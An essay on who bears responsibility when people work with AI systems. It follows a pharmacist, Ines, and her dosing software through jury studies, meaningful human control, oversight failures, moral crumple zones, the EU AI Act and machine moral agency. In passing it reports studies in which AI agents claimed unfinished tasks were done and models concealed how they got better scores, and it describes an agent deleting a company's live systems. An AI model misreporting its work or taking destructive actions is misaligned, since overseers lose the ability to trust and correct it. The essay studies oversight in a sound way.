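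These studies suggest that jurors may punish overruling more than following, but they include only cases that ended badly. Radiologists who correctly dismiss false alarms don't face a jury for doing so. An abnormality on a scan can also look obvious once it has been pointed out, and by the time of a trial the AI has already flagged it. The participants read short scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. In some countries, court-appointed experts decide such questions instead, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extends the research to them.

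Fear of liability may affect doctors even if the experiments don't predict verdicts well. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. If such worries lead them to accept warnings they believe to be false, patients will get unnecessary tests and treatment.

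### Is using AI becoming part of the standard of care?

Doctors generally do not have to use AI yet. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, states that using it is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. In the United States, the emphasis on customary care may slow the move toward requiring it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports an argument that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what a physician already intends to do. AI used only in this way cannot improve a physician's decisions, however accurate it becomes.

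The standard is nevertheless likely to change one tool at a time. Berz expects that once a body such as NICE recommends a system and the developer discloses its data and limitations, doctors will have to use it or explain why they did not. Evidence that the system works badly for patients like theirs would be a sufficient explanation, but general unease would not. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

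Suppose NICE endorsed Ines's dosing system and the developer disclosed that it had learned from very few kidney patients. Ines would then need a reason not to use it for most patients on the ward, but she would also need a reason to rely on it for the man whose kidneys were failing.

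## What must a person be able to know and do to stay responsible?

Ines can be at fault for failing to check a dose only if she had the time, the information and the authority to check it. Campaigners and diplomats faced a similar problem when they began debating weapons that choose their own targets. Armed forces commonly require only that an operator be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this requirement too loose because the operator may know little about the situation, have little time, and be swayed by how the system presents information.

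The critics asked instead for meaningful human control, which is control good enough for a person to be fairly held responsible. The British campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. This would avoid the situation Sparrow feared, in which nobody is responsible for a killing. Many governments and scholars liked the principle. But in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) objected that nobody had defined it precisely enough for engineers and lawmakers to apply.

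### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia of going outside may see a strong reason to go out, such as a person who needs help, and still be unable to act on it. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the hypnotist's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions from the theory.

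The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test is whether the system would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs. It does well only because most of the wolves were photographed in snow, so it would classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

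The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose the engineers who built Ines's dosing system know it was trained on data from very few patients with failing kidneys, but think catching bad doses is the pharmacists' job. Ines knows she answers for what she approves, but believes the system handles such patients well. Tracking fails because the system would recommend the same dose whether or not the man's kidneys worked. Tracing seems to fail too, because neither the engineers nor Ines understand both the machine and their own role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and call it a responsibility gap.

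The hospital could fix both failures without changing the software, by telling Ines about the weakness and giving her time to look at each patient's kidney results. The system as a whole would then respond to those results, because Ines is part of it.

The example also shows a problem with the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the condition by what people are in a position to understand, but they find a responsibility gap in the weapons case because of what people actually believe. Engineers who could easily have realised that they had a duty to warn the hospital may be to blame for not realising it, so there may be no gap.

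A person can meet both conditions without approving each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a weapon from a distance, but doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time.

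A system can also do terrible things while under meaningful human control. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is plainly to blame. The tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons count as relevant, which the theory leaves open. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. For example, two doses may be equally defensible if one risks a clot and the other a bleed. A system that picks one isn't ignoring anyone's reasons, but those reasons don't explain why it chose that dose over the other.

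### Which condition fails first?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look more closely at the person who supervises the machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer needs four things to do it effectively:

- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives the overseer none.
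- Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour may have everything else on the list.

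On this account, the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, so the racist overseer is ineffective but fully responsible. Taken literally, the account would excuse a pharmacist who never opens the kidney results, because responsibility depends on what she knows, not on what she should have known. In the case of a drunk driver, philosophers avoid this problem by tracing responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink.

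As a machine gets faster, its overseer usually loses the ability to judge its actions before she loses the ability to stop them. Suppose Ines needs 40 seconds to read a patient's results and one second to stop a dose. If the system releases each dose after ten seconds, she can still stop any dose, but she doesn't have time to read the results and work out which ones to stop. She loses the ability to stop them only if the system releases them in under a second.

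A more reliable machine leaves the overseer's power intact but gives her less reason to pay attention. If the system makes one mistake in 100,000 doses and Ines checks 200 doses a shift, she will encounter a mistake about once every 500 shifts. Sterz and colleagues note that it can be rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails. After a long time without bad consequences, people may fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Ines's self-control or intentions may then fail first, and her knowledge soon after, because she stops looking at the results that would reveal a mistake.

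If a machine becomes harder to understand, its overseer knows less about it, though a stop button still works equally well. The developers may also understand it less, which threatens tracking, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that people be able to verify how a system responds to human reasons.

Whichever way the machine changes, a person's knowledge is usually at risk before their power to intervene. Weak oversight is therefore easy to overlook, because a hospital can truthfully report that a pharmacist is able to stop every dose, even if the pharmacist doesn't know enough to tell which doses to stop.

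Designers can help by narrowing the overseer's task. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set, but this restriction also gives the person less control.

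### Ten drones and up to six options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such limits affect people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing camera. They then had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six, such as flying higher or landing immediately, but for all but one group, a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

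In each of the first nine incidents, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four and six options, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The participants with one option also made more correct decisions in the first nine incidents, and again the other groups did not differ significantly. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option decided faster and felt less autonomous.

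The gain in accuracy came from the design, because participants whose only available action was the right one could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. A program that pressed the button automatically would have saved all nine drones, so the human check could only make the results worse. People also felt least responsible in this condition. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

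They also conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided a meaningful choice remains. The evidence for this is weaker. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized differences between the groups but could have missed small ones. The participants were not experts, and their decisions had no real consequences.

No participant could have saved the drone in the tenth incident, so people with six options had no more control over the crash than people with one. They felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. People's feelings of responsibility therefore show how they understand their role, which matters for tracing, but not whether they had control or deserve blame. A designer might make operators feel responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

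Participants also gave the AI system a share of the responsibility. According to the paper's abstract, this share did not depend on the number of options, but in its results the share differed between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

### Setting the terms in advance

An AI agent that works through hundreds of small steps may offer no good moment for a human to intervene. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose agent answers her email and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of messages an hour. If it handled 30 an hour, it would get through 1,200 in a 40-hour week. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each decision would take her ten hours, and she would lose much of the benefit of having the agent.

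Reviewing an agent's decisions one at a time might not reveal a problem. For example, over a week an agent might decline many students' requests for supervision, each for a sensible reason such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Together, these refusals would cut the students off from a supervisor who cares about mentoring them.

Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her oversight before the agent acts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask her. She can still step in while it is working. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the instructions. In this case she might add that students take priority over journalists.

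This is one way to meet the tracking condition over a long series of actions. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to each reason to brake or give way, yet fail to respond to its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The email agent needs to respond to its user's broader commitments as well as to the message it is handling.

Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's account of answerability to the head of the group. On this account, she must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did everything right. Suppose the agent reveals a confidential manuscript in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she had no chance to respond to the reasons against revealing it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance, when she took precautions against leaks in general, and so she owes the manuscript's author an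 explanation.

A person is at fault if she gave the software poor instructions or never reviewed the results. If she did both well but the software did not follow her instructions, the company that provides it is responsible for that failure.

The proposal depends on the records she reviews being accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. If her agent's account of its work is unreliable, she could review that account conscientiously every week and still not know what the agent did. Baum and colleagues accept that organisations should put off using agents for high-risk work if nobody can yet build ones that people can oversee in this way. They also recognise that instructions and review meetings can become a ritual that creates only an illusion of control.

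### The moral crumple zone

An operator may take the blame for a system that he or she could hardly control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names such operators after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, however, protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments the operators relied on misleadingly suggested there was too much water. The operators shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission recommended better control-room design, but also stated that the accident would have been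 minor without human failures. Managers had known for weeks about the filter trouble that started the accident.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without the aircraft's usual protection against stalling. One of them raised the nose, although the way out of a stall is to lower it. When the nose rose too far, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones.

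American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that the rules encouraged this, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

Her evidence shows whom people blamed in public, but does not by itself show what anyone deserved. She accepts that the operators' actions made both accidents worse, and that the pilots had enough information to react. An operator can therefore be a moral crumple zone and still be partly to blame. It is unfair that designers and managers with at least as much control escape attention.

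Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered nothing. The technicians could not have known, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already faulted the manufacturer. The contrast suggests that a little control may be worse for an operator than none. If an operator has a warning light and a stop button, people can easily ask why she did not act, even if she had no realistic chance to act well.

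### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

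These provisions cover power and knowledge fairly well, but Sterz and colleagues criticise them for mixing very specific requirements, such as a stop button, with very vague ones. They also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This matters for Ines, whose system might go wrong because a laboratory sent it a false result. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. If they look only at the design, oversight could count as effective when a hospital buys a system with every required feature but gives its pharmacists only ten seconds per dose. Article 26 covers whether the hospital gave them enough support.

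The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Supporters of meaningful human control consider "judgment" too passive a word, because a commander could exercise judgment when launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards.

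By November 2015, nine states had called at the United Nations for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2023, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to work out by consensus the elements of a possible agreement and to report to a review conference in 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be binding.

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight protect institutions more than the people affected. Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). According to Sterz and colleagues, he found little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them, and his work raises the concern that a human check may merely make a flawed system look legitimate. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before anyone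 relies on that oversight. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), warn lawmakers against simply adding a person to compensate for a machine's weaknesses, because the combination has problems of its own.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how an operator who keeps formal responsibility may lose any practical chance to question the system. An organisation turns a legal principle into a procedure, then turns the procedure into a prompt that the operator must confirm.

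Sterz and colleagues reply that people have caught machines' errors in practice, and that researchers are finding ways to help them, such as training overseers on examples of failure. People may also be better at judging unusual cases. A check can be worth having even if it often fails. Suppose Ines's system recommends 100 dangerous doses a year and her ten-second check stops 20 of them. The hospital has good reason to keep the check, but it would be wrong to blame her for the other 80 if no pharmacist could have caught them in the time allowed.

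## Could the machine itself come to bear responsibility?

Suppose the dosing system improves until Ines can no longer improve on its doses, and the hospital lets it send them to the ward without her. It then gives a patient a dangerous overdose that no person checked. The system is still not necessarily to blame, because only a moral agent can be, and being good at a task does not make something a moral agent.

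List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions an agent must meet before people can hold it responsible. It must meet the same knowledge and control conditions as a person, and it must also be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. A better dosing system may have more information, and a hospital can give it more control, but neither change enables it to judge right from wrong. List thinks animals, which also pursue goals, are not responsible because they cannot make moral judgements.

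Four capacities come up repeatedly in the debate about whether a machine could be a moral agent:

- Responding to moral reasons means acting differently because of what is at stake for others. For example, the dosing system would lower a dose because the patient was terrified of another bleed.
- Having ends of one's own means being able to question a goal and give it up. The system would have to be able to ask whether preventing clots was worth the bleeds it caused.
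- Giving reasons means explaining a choice truthfully and reconsidering it if someone shows that the explanation is bad.
- Being affected by blame means being able to recognise that one has wronged someone, and to act differently as a result.

A system could get 99.9% of doses right without any of these four capacities, all of which a mediocre pharmacist has. The comparison is harder for systems with wider abilities, because a system that advises people on moral questions needs some skill in moral reasoning. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, doubts that even general intelligence would be enough. She points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they are not, the reason may be their wider difficulty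 in governing themselves.

### Responsibility by degrees

A machine might become responsible gradually, as a child does. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), introduces "autonomous power", which is how much a machine can do, perceive and decide on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous, since it explodes without a command, but it has little autonomous power because it has only one trigger and one action. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can track incoming missiles and fire at them without an operator, has more. Hellström predicts that people will become more inclined to hold robots morally responsible as the robots' autonomous power grows, especially if they can learn.

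Hellström finds support for this in how people assign responsibility in war. Politicians have wide freedom to act and bear a lot of responsibility, while soldiers under strict orders bear less. If soldiers start giving robots broad orders such as "Secure that hill", they may come to treat the robots as they treat other soldiers. The commander would not necessarily become less responsible. He compares this to parents, who share responsibility with their small children.

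People already blame machines to some extent, but Hellström accepts that the inclination to blame a robot does not justify blaming it. Autonomous power is a poor guide to moral agency. A dosing system that could order tests, choose drugs and discharge patients would have far more autonomous power than the one Ines uses, but it might understand no better why an overdose is bad.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) treats autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations as separate dimensions. A machine has what they call operational morality if its designers built their own values into it, as with a childproof safety catch on a gun. It has functional morality if it can detect and respond to some morally important features of a situation. A dosing system that recognised when a patient had refused treatment, and therefore withheld the drug, would have a little functional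 morality. Its developer could gradually add more, but would have to work on the system's moral sensitivity as well as its accuracy.

### Causing evil without being to blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can be a moral agent without having a mind. As Véliz explains, they call an agent morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but morally responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* calls this approach "mind-less morality" and argues that it avoids hard questions about whether machines have feelings or free will.

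On this view, the dosing system is accountable for the overdose even if it cannot give reasons for it, so "accountable" does not mean answerable. The hospital can identify the system as the source of the harm and switch it off without first deciding whether it has a mind. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent implies that people can evaluate it as responsible. The disagreement is partly about words. If accountability only requires being the source of a harm, it is close to causal responsibility, and finding a machine accountable does not reduce the blame on people.

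### The comparison with companies

People already hold companies responsible, although a company has no consciousness of its own. List discusses a ferry disaster in which investigators found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held nobody as responsible as seemed appropriate. He thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap.

List argues that a company can bear responsibility because it has procedures, such as ethics committees, for judging what is permissible and acting on that judgement. Outsiders can also challenge its actions by giving it reasons. He does not think something is responsible merely because blaming it would fill a gap, since people could then blame hurricanes. He sees nothing about electronic hardware that would prevent a machine from meeting the same conditions as a company, though he did not think existing systems could.

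List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or a legal representative takes on all of it. To build a system that can make moral judgements, developers could write explicit moral rules or train it on examples of good decisions. A system that follows explicit rules is easier to check in advance, but philosophers have found it extremely difficult to reduce morality to rules. A trained system may match human judgement better, but it is harder to verify. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. For instance, a regulator could measure how often a dosing system harms patients without assessing whether it understands harm.

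Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents are too different for the comparison to work. One important difference is that when someone gives a company a moral reason, a person hears it. List replies that it only matters whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so. This is a good reply about reasoning, but not about punishment. A fine costs a company's owners money, and its managers may lose their jobs. People inside the company therefore have a motive to prevent the next disaster, whereas a machine has nobody inside it who could lose anything.

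### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Véliz argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because a being that feels nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. Véliz thinks the robot is only following an instruction, and that the person's aching arms are not a reason for it to help, because it does not know what aching feels like and has no desire to relieve it.

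She also worries that a machine without feelings would have to follow a crude substitute for morality, such as never making people cry. That rule would lead it to refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the next unfamiliar situation might need another. This is a reason to doubt that the machine would behave well, but it does not show that feelings are necessary, since a machine might learn the exceptions without feelings or fail to learn them despite having feelings.

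Semler argues that a being without consciousness could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why actions are wrong. It could know what causes pain, that others want to avoid pain, and that inflicting it is bad, without feeling any itself. People judge that it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. Semler describes such a being, a "zombie", that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible just because it has never felt hurt.

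Véliz thinks that moral agents need some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind. The octopus example does not refute this view, because people who worry about octopuses have felt pain themselves. Semler acknowledges this, and also that no existing being is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. But she challenges her opponents to explain what a little experience of pain adds. They could answer that it makes an agent care about others, but Semler thinks a machine could want others to be well without feeling anything.

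Whether a machine that has wants but no feelings can be responsible depends on what blame is. If blaming someone means judging that they acted badly despite understanding the reasons against it, Semler's machine could be to blame. If blaming someone also means demanding that they feel guilt, a machine without feelings cannot meet the demand. Semler recognises that people who base responsibility on emotions may not accept her account.

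### Do language models respond to moral reasons?

Véliz's 2021 claim that people can only program an algorithm, and cannot persuade it with good reasons, does not describe today's language models well. If the head of a research group tells her email agent that a student is in distress, the agent may rearrange her meetings without being reprogrammed.

It is harder to find out whether the agent treats the student's distress as a moral reason. On Semler's account, an agent responds to moral reasons only if it would decide differently when the reasons were different. A researcher could test this by changing the student's situation while keeping the message's wording as similar as possible, and then changing the wording but not the situation. The agent's decision should depend on the situation, not the wording. Consistent results would be evidence that it responds to morally relevant facts, though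 it might only have learned which decisions people approve of. Semler does not think that using moral words accurately is enough to make a system a moral agent.

A moral agent should also be able to give its real reasons, and there is evidence that language models do not always do so. In Owen and Bye's research tests, the models hid or played down how they had got their better scores. The tests show that a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of its real reasons. They do not show that the models cannot respond to moral reasons, since people also lie about their work and are still moral agents.

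### Values that someone else chose

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä suppose for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still doubt that the robot would be responsible for its actions, because of how it acquired those values.

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of Ann, a philosopher who loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now loves working all day and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now have the same values.

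Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is like Beth because its values come from engineers. Learning from experience does not change this, because a robot needs a goal, such as maximising a reward, before it has any motivation to learn. Its engineers give it that goal, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

People do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influences do not always undermine autonomy, and that the problem is values that others impose and the agent cannot give up. But people may have such values too. Suppose parents select their daughter's genes to make her fiercely competitive, and as an adult she cheats a rival. Few people would excuse her because her parents designed her, even if she could never stop wanting to win. If the problem is instead that robots cannot revise their deepest goals, engineers might be able to build one that can, though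 they would have good safety reasons not to.

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) extends the argument to teams of people and machines. They argue that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible for what a team does either. Ines could then share the blame for an overdose with the hospital or the developer, but not with the dosing system, however much of the work it did.

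### Can retraining do the work of punishment?

People who suffer harm often look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that they will fail to find one more often as robots cause more harm, because robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. Compensation does not close it, because a family can receive the full cost of an injury and still want someone punished. The gap may also create more moral crumple zones, since an angry public can punish an operator more easily than a program.

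Hellström suggests that it may make sense to "punish" a robot if it learns from praise and blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also defends the idea and argues that engineers should make military robots responsive to human criticism and blame. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

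Like punishment, retraining can make a harm less likely to happen again, and a developer can test whether it has worked. But retraining, like the corrections that Tigard proposed, can be used on a system that has done nothing wrong. If 100 hospitals used copies of the same model and one copy harmed a patient, the developer would probably retrain them all, whereas if one pharmacist made a mistake, nobody would punish the others for it.

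A developer can retrain a system without the system recognising that it wronged anyone. A machine that changed its behaviour because it understood a criticism would come closer to responding to blame. Even that would not satisfy people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, unless the machine could suffer.

### Granting personhood in parts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, set aside what machines really are and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful. They argue that a society can grant part of the bundle without the rest. For example, it could let an AI agent make contracts and make it subject to penalties without letting it vote or deciding that it is conscious. People would need a reliable way to identify and reach the agent, such as an official register.

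Maritime law offers a precedent. A ship's owner may be in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can act against the ship itself and have it sold if the owner does not appear and pay. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to sue, but a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

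Their other main example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. The river's personhood is mainly about what people owe it, whereas the ship's is about what the ship owes others.

The distinction between moral and legal persons remains useful for questions about blame, although Leibo and colleagues reject a sharp line between the two. A court can sell a ship to pay for a collision without thinking that the ship did wrong. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes treating moral responsibility itself as a role that people and machines share within a larger system. A hospital could give its dosing system the role of checking kidney results, but the hospital would be to blame for doing so if the system was plainly unable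 to check them.

Critics of AI personhood fear that it would shield companies from responsibility. In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. List quotes Noel Sharkey's objection that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. List replies that a company's legal personhood does not absolve its directors and managers, so an AI system's personhood need not absolve the people behind it.

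This argument is convincing about blame but less so about payment, because a company's shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested. If an AI agent with £50,000 caused £5 million of harm and nobody else had to pay, the victims would recover 1% of their losses. List would address this by requiring assets, guarantees or insurance. Ships are also expensive, so seizing one puts pressure on its owner, but a company could cheaply replace "arrested" software with another copy. Personhood therefore seems most useful when victims cannot find an owner for the agent. Some legislatures have ruled it out.

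### Gradual, sudden or never?

None of these views implies that a machine becomes blameworthy just by getting better at its task. They differ on what else it would need, and so on how it would become blameworthy.

| View | What it would take | How the change would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hellström | Robots act more independently and learn | Gradually, as people become more inclined to blame them, rightly or wrongly |
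| Wallach and Allen | Machines gain moral sensitivity as well as autonomy | Gradually |
| Floridi and Sanders | For accountability, being the source of good or evil; for responsibility, the right intentional states as well | Some machines are already accountable, but greater skill need not make them responsible |
| List | A machine has enough information, control and moral judgement | Suddenly, if regulators set a threshold, though the abilities may develop gradually |
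| Semler | A machine can act on moral reasons and understand them | Perhaps gradually, and without consciousness |
| Véliz | A machine can feel pleasure and pain | Never, if machines remain without feelings |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | A machine has values that engineering did not impose on it | Probably never |
| Leibo and colleagues | A society decides to grant rights and responsibilities | One decision at a time |

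Even a gradual change in machines could lead to a sudden change in the law. Children develop moral understanding over many years, but the law sets an age at which they become criminally responsible.

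## If the operator's share falls, who takes it up?

When the hospital lets the dosing system send doses to the ward by itself, Ines has no part in them, but other people made the decisions that led to each dose. The developer chose the training records and judged the system ready to sell, and the hospital bought it and decided to run it without Ines. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make the same point about an AI agent that deletes a company's live systems. People set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They think the word "autonomous" hides these decisions. Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step commands, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral principles.

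The main alternative to responsibility passing to the machine is therefore that it passes to people who made earlier decisions. They are to blame only for what they did themselves, so they don't inherit Ines's blame. But their duties grow as hers shrink, because a hospital that removes the last human check needs better evidence that the system is safe.

People whose decision helped cause a harm deserve blame only if they also had enough control and knowledge. Ines could look at one patient's results, whereas the developer can know only how often the system fails and with which kinds of patients. A hospital that expects only one dangerous error a year cannot find a pattern in its errors, but if 100 such hospitals report theirs, the developer can expect about 100 a year. If 60 of those errors involved patients with failing kidneys, the developer would have good evidence of a weakness and could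 correct it everywhere. As the machine improves, the developer may become the only party able to find out how it fails, so the developer has a strong duty to collect the reports.

### Who directs the machine?

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that machines such as automated cars are agents, but not independent ones. In his account, a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has a basic kind of agency. More advanced agents also follow rules while they pursue a goal, and some do so under an authority that can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions and either defend or change them. Nyholm thinks today's machines collaborate with people who start, supervise and manage them. To find out who is responsible, he would look at the people in charge of the collaboration.

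He discusses two crashes from 2016. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google admitted it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars. The Tesla driver could in principle have taken over, but only Tesla could make the sensors better at detecting objects in strong sunlight.

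A company that can change a machine after a crash has a duty to prevent the next one. That ability doesn't make the company blameworthy for the first crash unless it should have known about the fault, but a second crash of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

Some philosophers accept that people supervise these machines but deny that the two collaborate, because the machines lack abilities that acting together requires. They would treat an automated car as a tool. This makes little difference to the hospital, which has to take care with its dosing system either way. A bigger problem for Nyholm is that the people involved may not be collaborating with one another. A driver may never have heard of the company that supplied the car's sensors. The two have no common plan, and neither supervises the other.

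### The operator as teacher

Some operators also influence what a machine does long after they stop working with it. Suppose the dosing system learns from pharmacists' corrections, and Ines always cuts the dose for patients over 80 because she once saw one bleed badly. The system learns to cut the dose too. A year after she leaves, it gives an 82-year-old too little blood thinner, and he has a stroke.

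Ines helped to cause the stroke, but her share under Douer and Meyer's measure would be zero because she took no part in the decision. Even if she still worked there, her habit would count towards the machine's share, since her choice could already be predicted from the recommendation. A falling human share can therefore mean that the machine now reproduces the operator's judgement, including any mistakes.

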